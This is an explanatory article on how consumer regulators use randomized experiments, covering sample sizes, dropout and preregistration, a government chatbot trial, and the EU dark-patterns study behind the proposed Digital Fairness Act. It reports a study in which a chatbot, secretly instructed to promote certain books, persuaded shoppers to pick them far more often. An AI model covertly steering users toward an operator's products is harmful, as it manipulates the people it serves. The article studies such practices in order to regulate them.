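# Randomized behavioral experiments as evidence for AI consumer protection rules

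## Why regulators run randomized experiments on consumers

A randomized behavioral experiment assigns people by chance to different versions of something, such as a web page, a letter or a chatbot, and compares what the groups then do. Consumer regulators use these experiments to decide whether a business practice needs a rule, and which rule would work. For example, shoppers might choose a book through a search page or by talking to a chatbot that the shop has secretly told to promote some titles. A regulator would have to decide what, if anything, to require of the shop.

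The regulator could ban hidden promotion, require a "sponsored" label, make the shop leave promotion off until the customer turns it on, or rely on a general duty not to mislead. All four options assume that the instruction to the chatbot causes people to buy differently and that the rule would reverse this effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on nearly the same case. Shoppers chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% with a search page.

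### What random assignment adds

Without an experiment, the regulator would start from complaints, surveys and the shop's sales records. Complaints come only from people who noticed a problem, and people don't complain about a policy they don't know they have. In a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, 19% of people who had bought insurance as an add-on to another purchase did not know three or four months later that they owned it (*General Insurance Add-Ons Market Study*, 2015). Surveys have a related weakness, because buyers are unaware of many influences on their purchases, as Iscenko, Duke and colleagues point out in *How does selling insurance as an add-on affect consumer decisions?* (2014). A buyer therefore cannot report how much the layout of a price swayed her.

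Sales records show what people did, but they can mislead about a chatbot's effect because people who like chatbots may differ from people who like search pages. Suppose half of all shoppers are easily led and take a promoted book 30% of the time, while the careful half take one 14% of the time. Both groups behave the same way on a chatbot as on a search page, so the chatbot has no effect. But if three quarters of the easily led shoppers use the chatbot and three quarters of the careful ones use the search page, chatbot users will take promoted books 26% of the time and search users 18%. Statisticians call the source of this eight-point gap selection bias. They can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

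With random assignment, shoppers don't choose whether they get the chatbot. If a coin toss decides, both groups will contain about the same share of easily led people and of every other type, including types the researcher has never thought of. Any difference in what the groups buy must then come from the chatbot or from luck, and the effect of luck shrinks as the groups grow.

The treatment effect is the average outcome in the group that got the change minus the average in the comparison group. Take 2,000 shoppers, split at random into two groups of 1,000, and score each shopper 1 for taking a promoted book and 0 for taking any other. If 300 of the chatbot users and 220 of the search users take a promoted book, then:

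treatment effect = 300/1,000 − 220/1,000 = 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

The difference is eight percentage points, or a relative increase of 36%. The relative figure sounds much larger, so it is worth checking which one a press release gives. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points. But eight points is an average effect, which doesn't show how many shoppers the chatbot put off. It may have won over 80 shoppers in every thousand and put off none, or won over 130 and put off 50.

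Real effects are often smaller. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2023), in a guide to its own use of experiments, describes a trial that Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, ran with 137,876 customers of two large suppliers. Among customers who got no letter, 1% switched to another energy deal. The rate was 2.4% among those who got an Ofgem letter listing three cheaper tariffs, and 3.4% when the letter carried their own supplier's name. The letters therefore raised switching by 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points. If Ofgem had written to everyone and compared the number of switchers before and after, it could not have separated effects that small from the effect of an ordinary change in energy prices.

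### How the method reached regulators

Governments first used these experiments to test their own letters and forms. The British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team in 2010, in the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office, to apply psychology and behavioral economics to policy. According to Nesta's *The Behavioural Insights Team and randomised controlled trials*, the team was to close after two years unless it could, among other things, show a tenfold return on its cost. It survived because of its work on tax letters. By the team's own count, simpler wording and messages such as one saying that nine in ten people pay on time brought forward more than £200 million in payments across tens of trials.

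The team then argued that the rest of government should work the same way. *Test, Learn, Adapt* (Haynes, Service and colleagues) describes a 2003 trial in which the Department for Work and Pensions gave some people on incapacity benefit extra support, at an average cost of £1,400 each, and found that they did no better than people on the standard service. Without the comparison group, the department could easily have credited the scheme with every job its participants found. Trials could also be cheap. When the team tested text messages to people with unpaid court fines, the courts already recorded who paid, so the only cost was staff time.

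The Behavioural Insights Team left government in 2014 as a company owned jointly by the Cabinet Office, the charity Nesta and the team's employees. Nesta has been its sole owner since December 2021, and the team says it has grown from seven people to more than 200. In the United States, an executive order of September 2015 established a Social and Behavioral Sciences Team in the White House. The General Services Administration, which supported that team, has an Office of Evaluation Sciences that runs trials with other federal agencies. The office has completed more than 130 collaborations, according to its recruitment page, and was still recruiting evaluators in June 2026.

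Regulators then set up their own behavioral units. In April 2013 the FCA published its first paper on behavioral economics, along with a trial of letters urging customers to claim compensation. The CMA created a Behavioural Hub in 2019. Ofcom, the communications regulator, built up its own team as it prepared to regulate online safety, because it reasoned that it needed to understand how people make decisions online.

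Regulators were drawn to experiments partly because of the kind of remedy they could test. In *Behavioural economics and financial market regulation*, Hunt and Kelly (2015), writing as FCA staff, prefer small prompts to heavier rules wherever the prompts work, because they cost little and leave people free to choose. They also warn that small details determine whether a prompt works, which is why prompts should be tested. One firm's reminder letters to savers whose introductory interest rate was ending raised switching by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. But when FCA researchers looked at bank records, they found that annual account summaries, which seem just as sensible, had made no difference to overdraft charges or switching.

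In *Finding the 'unicorns'*, Halpern (2019), then head of the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote that fewer than one in four tested ideas succeed. This did not trouble him, because a hundred cheap tests pay for themselves if twenty of them work. That reasoning suits a tax office with a hundred letters to try better than it suits a regulator, which usually has one market to fix, a deadline, and a short list of remedies, most of which may do nothing.

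A remedy can also change the behavior it targets without improving consumers' finances. In an FCA field experiment that the CMA cites, credit card customers setting up automatic payments could no longer choose to pay only the monthly minimum. Many chose larger automatic payments, but they made fewer payments by hand, some never set up an automatic payment at all, and their debts fell no faster. Wegrich and Lodge (2022), in *Behavioural insights and regulatory authorities*, see this as the general experience of British regulators, who hoped for low-cost solutions but mainly gained a better understanding of how rules go wrong.

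### The harm question and the remedy question

A rule-maker may want to know whether a practice leads consumers into worse choices (the harm question) or whether a proposed change leads them into better ones (the remedy question). In the bookshop example, a test for harm compares the promoting chatbot with a neutral one, while a test of a remedy compares the promoting chatbot with and without a label. Evidence of harm therefore doesn't establish whether the label helps. The CMA expects most of its own experiments to concern remedies, though it notes that one study can often serve both purposes, because the group that gets no remedy shows how bad the existing practice is.

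The FCA's study of add-on insurance tested whether the way it is sold harms consumers. Participants shopped on a simplified website for five products in turn, each with optional insurance, while Iscenko and colleagues varied how the site sold the insurance. The most consistent harm came from showing the insurance price only when participants bought the main product, which led them to shop around less, pay more and make worse decisions. Quoting the price of an annual policy by the month also reduced shopping around but, to the researchers' surprise, did not make people more likely to buy.

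After the experiment, the FCA banned opt-out selling, in which a firm adds the extra for you, for instance with a pre-ticked box. The ban took effect in April 2016. It did not follow directly from the experiment, and Iscenko and colleagues do not list the pre-ticked box among the features they tested. To estimate the ban's likely effect, the FCA looked at insurers that had already dropped the practice, and at evidence that sales fall by around 40% to 50% when customers have to opt in. The experiment showed that the form of the sale was a cause of the trouble, and company data was used to estimate the size of the benefit. A regulator planning a ban will probably need both kinds of evidence.

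Other rules depend on the remedy question. Experiments are close to ideal for studying defaults (settings that apply unless the user changes them) because they can test the rule itself. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) includes figures from an earlier trial on a mock video site. When the site preselected all types of content, 15% of adults switched to a reduced-sensitivity setting. With nothing preselected, 24% chose that setting, and when it was the default, 42% kept it. The trial establishes that the default strongly affects which setting people end up with, but the regulator has to argue separately for which setting is good for them.

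Tests of disclosure rules, which require a business to tell consumers something, are easy to run but also easy to design badly. The Danish competition authority showed 1,463 children videos by online influencers, some with the standard advertising label and some with a more conspicuous one. The conspicuous label raised the share who recognized an influencer's advertisement from 62% to 70%. When offered a prize afterwards, children who had seen either label still tended to prefer the things they had just seen advertised. This result supports a claim that the label informs people, but not that it protects them from the advertisement's influence.

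A general duty, such as a duty not to mislead customers, lets the firm decide how to comply. Once a legislature has imposed such a duty, experiments can help show whether a given design breaches it or which designs would satisfy it, but they cannot determine whether the duty should be imposed in the first place. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, requires some large platforms to offer users controls over what they see, and Ofcom commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team to compare ways of getting people to use such controls.

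### Laboratory, online and field experiments

In a laboratory experiment, participants do a simplified task in a controlled room, often at a university. The Office of Fair Trading, a predecessor of the CMA, used one, with two nameless shops selling unlabelled products, to compare ways of presenting prices. The agency drew on the findings when it challenged airlines over card surcharges and agreed with supermarkets on principles for discounts.

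In an online experiment, researchers recruit members of a survey panel to use a mock website, app or chatbot on their own screens. Iscenko and colleagues allow four to six months for such work, from design to analysis. The choices are often hypothetical, but participants in the bookshop study received the book they chose or could take a dollar instead.

A field experiment is run on real customers of a service, often without their noticing. The FCA ran one with a large pawnbroker whose customers were failing to collect money it owed them after it sold their pawned goods. Some of the 569 customers got a plain reminder letter in a blue envelope. The collection rate was 22% among those who got the letter and 11% among the rest.

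Regulators do not always run these experiments in the field, partly because they need a firm to deliver the letter or change the screen, and the firms that volunteer may not be typical. Field researchers also usually see only what people did in the end, whereas on a mock website they can also see which offers people opened along the way. And it is hard to justify ethically exposing real customers to a practice the regulator suspects of hurting them just to measure the damage.

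Iscenko and colleagues trust experiments in simplified settings to show that an effect exists and to rank designs, but not to measure the effect's size in the real market. They conclude that such an experiment alone is unlikely to be enough to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs.

Companies face fewer of these obstacles. They constantly run field experiments, called A/B tests, on their own customers. The CMA notes that Google ran more than 700,000 experiments in its search business in 2021. A firm may well know how its interface affects people years before a regulator investigates.

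### Chatbots that sell and chatbots that keep company

In chatbot selling, a conversational AI system recommends products while its operator, or an advertiser who pays the operator, gains from some of the user's choices. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Its maker usually gains from the user's time or subscription.

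The FCA's predecessor once commissioned an experiment to compare forms of disclosure, in which professional salespeople sold loan insurance to consumers face to face. Iscenko and colleagues report that the salesperson's skill had the largest effect on whether people bought, which is a discouraging precedent for labels. A chatbot can bring that skill to every customer at once, and it words its pitch differently each time, so an inspector has no fixed screen to examine. Researchers can still assign the chatbot's instructions at random, as Salvi and colleagues did, and measure their average effect over thousands of different conversations.

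AI companions are harder to fit into this scheme. A bad book purchase is over in minutes and easy to count, but any harm from a companion may occur over weeks and affect a user's money, sleep or friendships. Some users may also benefit, so even the choice of which outcome to measure is open to dispute. Regulators also can't reliably separate companions from shopping assistants, since a companion can recommend a purchase and a shopping assistant can be friendly.

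## How a regulator's experiment is designed and analysed

A regulator has to decide what to measure before it recruits anyone, because that choice affects nearly everything else in the experiment, including the number of participants needed. The regulator usually starts with a policy question and a hypothesis, then prepares a mock product, a comparison group, an outcome measure and a written plan. Recruitment, randomization, analysis and a report follow.

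A trial from November 2023 illustrates these steps well, partly because the researchers later explained why it had not suited their question. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), 5,019 British adults answered questions using government web pages. About a fifth of them saw only the page, and the rest also had one of four chatbots. Newer models have long since replaced the OpenAI model the chatbots ran on, so the results are not a guide to what a chatbot can do for people today.

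### From policy question to hypothesis

No single experiment can answer a policy question such as "Should government websites have chatbots?", because the answer depends on accuracy, cost, public trust and much else. A hypothesis is a narrower claim, which can turn out to be false, about how a specific change affects a specific outcome in a specific group of people. One hypothesis for the chatbot trial would be that adults who can consult a chatbot on a government page answer more questions correctly than adults who see the page alone.

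The usual mistake in designing an experiment is to test something that cannot affect the regulator's decision. Before running one, the CMA therefore asks whether it could reasonably act on the result, and whether it is uncertain enough about the answer to need an experiment. The FCA's *When and how we use field trials* (2018) commits the regulator to testing only options it could turn into rules, guidance or voluntary agreements.

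### Online or in the field

In 2023 the CMA published its reasoning on how it chooses between types of experiment. Once it has decided that an experiment is worth the cost and delay, it mainly considers external validity and whether it can recruit enough of the right people. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, products and times. Field experiments usually have better external validity, but recruitment is harder because they need a firm's cooperation.

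The CMA accepts an online experiment when the real decision happens on a screen that researchers can copy closely, or when the question is how a bias works rather than how large its effect is. It trusts such experiments less where choices are stressful, high-stakes, highly personalized, repeated, spread over a long time or influenced by other people, and most of these conditions apply to AI companions.

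Some rules also work only if every firm follows them. If the FCA wants all firms to display costs in the same way so that customers can compare them, a mock comparison site can test the idea, but a field trial with one firm cannot. Online experiments can also narrow a long list of designs. *Using online experiments for behaviourally informed consumer policy* (Nieboer, 2020) suggests that a regulator with 15 candidate label designs should reduce the number online before running a field trial.

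Deadlines narrow the choice further. The CMA estimated in 2023 that experiments often take 6, 12 or even 18 months, while the law gives it 12 months for a market study and 18 for a market investigation, which it may be able to extend by six. It can now order firms to run trials after an investigation has ended, but CMA (2026) guidance restricts these to comparing formats or channels for information remedies that it has already decided to impose. The CMA expects most of these trials to take about eight months. Its *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) justifies them by saying that such remedies are very unlikely to change once the CMA has fixed them. The CMA may also gain a wider power. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a consultation that closed in March 2026 included a proposal to let it require A/B tests from businesses whose algorithms it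 is investigating.

### The mock product and the comparison group

Participants in the chatbot trial did two tasks in random order, each with three multiple-choice questions. In one, their landlord was raising the rent by 35% three months into a one-year fixed term, and they had to work out whether this was legal and what to do next. The other was about constipation in a child.

The comparison group saw the ordinary government page. A second group also had a basic chatbot in the corner of the screen, and a third had a cartoon character there with the words "Ask Arthur". Both corner bots expanded by themselves if the participant ignored them for 15 seconds. The fourth and fifth groups had a chatbot that filled the top of the page. The two versions looked alike, but one opened with a message about how it worked and the limits of AI advice.

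The opening message is the main difference between the last two groups, so comparing them isolates the effect of the warning. The comparison between the basic bot and the plain page is harder to interpret because the bot offered answers but also opened a window that interrupted participants' reading. If participants with the basic bot did worse, either could be the cause. Changing several things at once is a common flaw, and adding another group fixes it but costs more money.

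Comparing groups may also fail to show whether a measure deterred the right people. In Britain, people who want to buy certain high-risk investments must certify that they are wealthy or experienced investors. The FCA tested obstacles to false certification, such as checkboxes and a request for written evidence, and a combination of them reduced certification by 36%. But the researchers had no verified record of who qualified, so the obstacles might have deterred people who did. According to the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission's *Reducing consumer harm through regulatory experimentation*, they solved this by randomly assigning some participants to a survey that estimated how many would qualify.

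A mock product always leaves things out. Nieboer asks researchers to consider how each omission could bias the result. Nieboer's example is a test of a mortgage cost calculator on a site without lenders' names. Participants might find the task unrealistic and care less about cost, which would make the calculator look less useful than it is. If it helps them anyway, that is stronger evidence that it works. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell whether the calculator is ineffective or the missing names hid its effect.

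In the chatbot trial, participants with a chatbot gave slightly fewer correct answers than those with the page alone. The Behavioural Insights Team checked the conversations and found that the bots had not given wrong information. The team thought the chatbot was a distraction because participants only had to pick a few facts out of a short, clear page. It thought a chatbot might have helped with a harder task, such as interpreting the tax code or working out eligibility for childcare. An easy task puts a chatbot at a disadvantage, so the trial could not show whether one would be useful when people need help. A small pilot using the page alone would have shown how much room there was for improvement.

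### Recruitment and sample size

Quotas can make an online panel match the population on age, region and similar traits, but panel members spend more time online than other people and look harder for good deals. Some may now have AI write their answers. The CMA cites evidence that such panels measure the difference between two versions better than they measure how common something is in the population. By that reasoning, the finding that 40% of participants messaged the chatbot is less dependable than the finding that the large bots attracted more messages than the small ones.

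A cross-section of the public is the wrong sample for some questions. The FCA recruited people nearing retirement for an experiment on drawing a pension, because others would have had little idea what they wanted from the product.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the regulator wants to be able to detect. It must also fix two error rates. The significance level is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and both the CMA and the FCA usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that each person either does or doesn't achieve, such as giving the right answer, the number needed in each group is:

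n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share expected in the comparison group and p₂ the share expected with the change. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets measure how much individual answers vary, which is the noise that the effect has to stand out from. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

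Two groups therefore need about 3,120 people. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the detectable effect multiplies the sample by four.

| Rise to detect | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 770 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 50% to 52.5% | 6,260 | 12,520 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 78,400 |

With about 1,000 people per group, the chatbot trial could reliably detect differences of a little over six percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. Effects are harder to detect when few people use the chatbot. If it raises the share of correct answers by ten points among people who use it, but only 40% do, the average for the whole group rises by four points. Detecting that takes about 2,440 people per group, instead of the 385 needed if everyone used it.

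Choosing the effect size a trial should be able to detect is a policy matter. The FCA prefers to work out how large an effect would make a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and to design the trial around that. A regulator that can only afford a small sample may be tempted to assume a large effect. A study designed this way will probably miss a modest effect, and will probably exaggerate it if it finds one.

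### Randomization and dropout

A computer usually assigns participants to groups. In field trials, the firm's own systems may have to do this, and mistakes can ruin the trial, so the FCA usually draws the groups itself from a list of anonymous customer numbers. Customers may also talk to each other, so a letter sent to one may influence a neighbor in the comparison group. Researchers can deal with this by randomizing whole towns, though this somewhat reduces statistical power.

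Online, dropout is the greater threat, because the groups may stop being alike if one version drives more people away. The final groups in the chatbot trial ranged from 1,090 people with the plain page to 914 with the large bot that carried a warning. If the computer gave each person an equal chance of joining any group, luck would produce sizes this uneven in only about one in 500 trials. The team may have planned unequal groups. But the chatbot filled the top of the page in the two smallest groups, and if impatient people left when they saw it, those who stayed were not quite comparable with the other groups. The team's slides give only the final counts, so we can't tell whether the sizes differ because of the design or because of dropout.

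Nieboer recommends reporting whether dropout rates differ between groups and whether different kinds of people drop out. If so, researchers can fill in the missing results with a pessimistic assumption, ideally following a rule they set in advance, and check whether the effect remains.

### What to measure

Comprehension is the easiest outcome to measure, as the chatbot trial did with multiple-choice questions. Stated intention is nearly as easy, but people tend to overestimate how likely they are to act. A hypothetical choice in a mock shop is closer to real behavior, though the evidence on how well it predicts real choices is mixed.

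Participants take a choice more seriously when real money is at stake. The FCA's add-on insurance experiment gave participants money to spend, and those who declined the insurance could lose some of it. Payment can also change what an experiment tests. In its pensions experiment, the FCA paid a bonus to people who found the cheapest product. This design tests whether a cost summary helps people who are trying to compare prices, but not whether it makes people want to compare them.

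Regulators care most about consumer welfare, meaning how well off people end up, but it is the hardest outcome to observe because the researcher needs a standard for a good choice. One method is to include a product that is at least as good as the others in every respect and better in some, and to count the people who miss it. Another is to let people trade for many rounds, as the Office of Fair Trading did in its laboratory experiment on price displays. According to the FCA and CMA's *Helping people get a better deal* (2018), 166 people shopped for 30 rounds each. The largest welfare losses, compared with simple unit prices, came from time-limited offers and from drip pricing, in which the seller reveals the full price bit by bit.

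Researchers often have to measure a stand-in for harm. In an experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission, points worth almost nothing led people on a mock trading app to trade 39% more. The Commission's concern about this rests on separate evidence that frequent traders often earn poorer returns.

A design can do well on one outcome and badly on another. In the chatbot trial, people with a chatbot found the task easier and liked government AI more, but they answered less accurately. The ranges below cover the four designs:

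| Outcome in the chatbot trial | Page alone | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the task challenging | 62% | 64–69% |
| Think government should use AI for such tasks | 63% | 72–77% |
| Agree that AI is trustworthy | 46% | 53–59% |
| Accuracy, scored from 0 to 6 | Higher | Slightly lower |

A team that measured only attitudes would have called all four chatbots a success.

Experiments on labels show a similar gap between understanding and buying. In a Dutch online experiment that the CMA describes, 32% of people could explain a tag on a paid search result when it read "sponsored", and 50% to 55% could when it read "paid position". The share who said they had taken the tag into account rose from 14% to between 31% and 35%. Earlier, the Dutch consumer authority had studied a real platform that added a label for paid results to its website before its app. The label had no statistically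 significant effect on how much customers bought from the sellers who paid. The authority tested the clearer wording only after that study, so it might do better on a live site, but good comprehension scores are weak evidence that it would.

### The written plan and the ethics review

An analyst with twenty outcomes and several ways to clean the data can nearly always find a statistically significant result, even without meaning to cheat. Preregistration limits this. Before seeing the data, researchers publish a dated plan setting out the hypotheses, the main outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. The CMA aims to post a summary with a public repository, and to log the plan internally when the case is confidential. The FCA's template requires researchers to separate the tests the trial was designed for from exploratory ones. A plan does little good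 if it is vague, or if nobody compares it with the final report.

Most regulators' experiments also need an ethical review, because one of the versions tested may harm participants and researchers may have to mislead them. Researchers may need to hide a study's purpose because people who know it is about small print will read the small print. In six online trials, including several on privacy policies and contract terms, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019) did not tell participants what the trials were for. The FCA lets researchers disguise the purpose of a laboratory experiment if people have agreed to take part and the researchers record their reasons for disguising it.

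The FCA does not usually ask for consent in field trials, because asking would change who takes part and how they behave. Researchers must instead judge whether most reasonably informed people would accept the risk, given the benefits. This leaves a lot to the researchers' judgement, and the FCA admits that its procedure involves less scrutiny than a university's. A manager from outside the project reviews ordinary cases, and two reviewers, at least one from outside the FCA, review risky ones. The FCA also asks for extra care when many participants are vulnerable. A payday borrower, for example, may face the same risk as anyone else in a trial but suffer far more if it goes wrong.

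The FCA is unlikely to approve a test of something that already looks harmful, unless firms are doing it anyway and it can serve as the comparison. A regulator can therefore test a fairer version of a dubious sales practice on some customers while the others go on as before. It has much less room to expose people to a dubious practice they would not otherwise encounter, which restricts experiments on AI companions in particular. The FCA also argues that imposing an untested policy on everyone may be less ethical than trying it on a few people.

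### Analysis

The main analysis should be by intention to treat, comparing everyone assigned to a version with everyone in the comparison group, whether or not they used what was on offer. In the chatbot trial, the chatbots' estimated effect on accuracy under this analysis was small and negative. But participants who messaged a bot scored higher than those who had access to one and didn't use it. A firm promoting its chatbot could truthfully quote that second comparison, but it would mislead because of selection bias. As the team pointed out, the participants who sent messages may have been the keenest.

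Researchers also remove careless participants, such as those who finish too fast, click at random or fail an attention check, a question that tells them to pick a particular answer. This reduces noise but raises two problems. Real customers are often distracted, so a warning that works on people who pass the checks may fail on the public. And if the checks come after people have seen their version, the version can affect who passes. Checking attention before assignment avoids the second problem.

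Multiple comparisons also increase the risk of false positives. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one, so four independent tests have a 19% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁴). The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With four tests, the sample needed to detect a rise from 50% to 55% goes up from 1,560 per group to about 2,220. The chatbot team's slides show seven attitude questions for each of four designs, which makes 28 comparisons with the plain page. One or two would probably pass the 5% test even if the chatbots had changed nothing. The rise in support for government AI is far too large to explain this way, but the difference in trust could easily be chance, since 92% found the information trustworthy with the plain page and 89% with the bot that carried a warning.

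Claims about subgroups need the most caution. The FCA's *Digital engagement practices*, a 2024 experiment on trading apps with over 9,000 people, found some evidence that features such as prize draws and push notifications affected women and people with low financial literacy more than others. Regulators care about such differences because a rule may exist to protect one group. But an effect that is significant among women and not among men does not prove that the effects differ, since the result for men may be less precise, so the researcher has to test the difference directly. Detecting a five-point gap between the effects in two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall. For this reason the CMA wants researchers to name their subgroups beforehand.

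A trial may find no effect because it was too small to detect one. The chatbot team concluded that warning people about the risks of AI did not affect their trust in it, because 59% trusted AI both with and without the warning. But each group had fewer than 1,000 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real change of three or four percentage points.

### The report

The CMA and the FCA both aim to publish their results, whatever the findings. A useful report describes who took part, includes screenshots of what they saw, and gives the size and uncertainty of each effect. It also keeps to the outcomes in the plan and notes where the researchers departed from it.

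Summaries for a wider audience tend to lose detail. The Behavioural Insights Team reported in its slides that the chatbots made no overall difference to how long people took, and that 46% of the comparison group thought AI trustworthy. In its blog post about the same trial, it wrote that people with a chatbot took longer, and put trust in AI at 56% without one and 63% with one. The effect on trust is in the same direction in both, but a regulator who wanted to quote it would have to find out which figures to use.

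The team also recommended that government expand its use of simple AI tools, because this would probably build trust and familiarity. The trial supports that prediction but gives less support to the recommendation, because the people whose trust rose also got more answers wrong.

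## How experimental findings became platform rules

An experiment affects the law only if officials, legislators or judges use it, and at each step they can drop the conditions attached to its result. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an experiment in 2022 that it had paid for. The Commission cited the study in its 2024 evaluation of EU consumer law, and on 11 November 2026 it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

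### The Commission's experiment on dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers posing as customers for the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2022) visited the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them. The most common included hidden information, preselected options, nagging and difficult cancellation. The count did not show whether these patterns led people into bad choices, so the study also included a randomized experiment on 7,430 people in Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden.

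The researchers later published the experiment in an economics journal. In *The transaction test* (2026), Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues object that most earlier work treats a design as manipulative if it raises sales, although a design can also raise sales by making a good offer easier to understand. They wanted to count bad choices instead, so they had to find out beforehand what each participant wanted.

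Participants first stated, on a scale from 0 to 5 euros, how much they valued an entertainment service keeping their data private. Similar questions about four other features disguised the purpose. Participants then chose between two packages that were alike except that one sold their data to third parties and cost less. The software set the discount €2.50 below each person's valuation, so someone who valued privacy at €4 could save only €1.50 by giving it up. The researchers counted choosing the cheaper package as inconsistent, and they paid participants ten times as much for a consistent choice.

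The computer assigned some participants to a plain page and others to one of three dark patterns. The first hid the data-sharing terms behind a three-dot menu. The second showed an emotional message that played on people's fear of regretting a missed offer. The third paired that message with a picture chosen to match the participant's self-reported extroversion. Other groups saw a dark pattern followed by a confirmation prompt that summarized their choice and let them change it.

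In a second random draw, the researchers paid half of the people to explain their decision and the other half to decide quickly. The first group represented the "average consumer" of EU law, who is reasonably attentive, and the second represented vulnerable consumers.

| Page shown | Paid to explain the choice | Paid to decide quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page, inconsistent choices | 38% | 45% |
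| Three dark patterns together, inconsistent choices | 47% | 51% |
| Hidden information, effect | about 12 points | about 6 points |
| Emotional message, effect | about 6 points | about 4 points |
| Emotional message with matched picture, effect | about 10 points | about 6 points |

(Most of the effects of single practices are conversions from the standard deviations in an earlier version of the paper, *Testing for Manipulation*.)

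Dark patterns increased inconsistent choices by six points among hurried people, who stood in for vulnerable consumers, and by nine points among careful people. This result is easy to misreport because hurried people still made more inconsistent choices under dark patterns, 51% against 47%, but they also did worse on the plain page. Time pressure is also a poor proxy for vulnerability because it can't represent debt, loneliness or old age, the conditions that a rule to protect vulnerable people would mostly address.

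The confirmation prompt did not measurably reduce inconsistent choices. Among careful participants, 47% chose inconsistently with or without it, and among hurried ones the difference was a couple of points, which could be due to chance. With all the dark patterns pooled, the experiment could have detected an improvement of about five points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. It was much less able to detect differences between individual practices. If participants were divided evenly among the sixteen groups, each group had about 460 people, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of nine points or more. The ranking of the three dark patterns is therefore uncertain.

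More than a third of careful participants chose against their stated preference on the plain page, despite the tenfold payment. Some had probably misunderstood the task or changed their minds. These choices don't invalidate the comparison between pages, since similar people saw each one, but they are a reason not to read 47% as the share of Europeans whom dark patterns deceive.

In a follow-up experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues wrote two versions of the same pushy page, with emotional wording and a colored button. One steered people toward the worse package and the other toward the better one. The first raised inconsistent choices by 18 points and the second lowered them by 15. A count of sales would not have shown this difference, and a regulator who looked only at whether the page changed behavior would have suspected both versions.

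### Counting sign-ups

The best-known American evidence on whether dark patterns work comes from a 2021 article, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. The researchers falsely told nearly 2,000 American adults that they had been enrolled in an identity-protection plan that would cost money after a free period, then let them keep or refuse it. The comparison group saw a plain choice. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the accept button. A third group saw aggressive ones, including extra screens they could not skip for several seconds and a confusingly worded final question.

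| Version | Share who kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one largely did not. A company that wants repeat customers would therefore do better with the mild version, which is also less likely to lead to complaints to a regulator. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people. A second, larger experiment tested the techniques separately, and hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were among the most effective.

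In their working paper, Bogliacino and colleagues criticize this design for measuring only take-up and for relying on a ruse. A person who kept the plan might have wanted it. That seems unlikely for most of the extra subscribers, because Luguri and Strahilevitz found that raising the price made no real difference to acceptance, which is odd if people were weighing up the offer. Still, the sign-up figures don't show how many subscribers were worse off, and the European experiment was designed to measure something much closer to that.

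### From the study to the Fitness Check

The European Commission first used its study to enforce existing law. In a 2023 press release, it announced that it would contact traders identified in the study and ask them to correct the problems. This relied more on the inspection of websites than on the experiment.

The European Commission next used the study in its Fitness Check, published on 3 October 2024, which formally evaluated three consumer protection directives. The Commission's web page on the *Digital Fairness Act* lists the behavioral study among the analyses that supported the evaluation. The Commission concluded that the directives were still necessary but left gaps, and it named dark patterns among the most harmful practices. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the evaluation gives false urgency claims as an example of how dark patterns pressure consumers. According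 to a summary of the *Fitness Check of EU Consumer Law on Digital Fairness*, the Commission also examined AI chatbots, so the evaluation covered far more practices than the experiment had tested.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, criticized the evidence for the Digital Fairness Act in a joint industry letter. The letter cites a finding by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's evaluations and impact assessments internally, that the evidence was insufficiently robust. The signatories have an interest in a weaker law, and the Board's opinion dates from October 2024, two years before the proposal, and concerns the Fitness Check. But the experiment alone would be a narrow base for a general law, since it tested only three designs on one purchase involving one kind of privacy.

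### The ban on manipulative design

In the explanatory memorandum to its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission presents the new rules as a response to gaps that the Fitness Check identified. The experiment is therefore linked to the draft law only indirectly, through the Fitness Check. The draft would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state had to write into national law, with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU.

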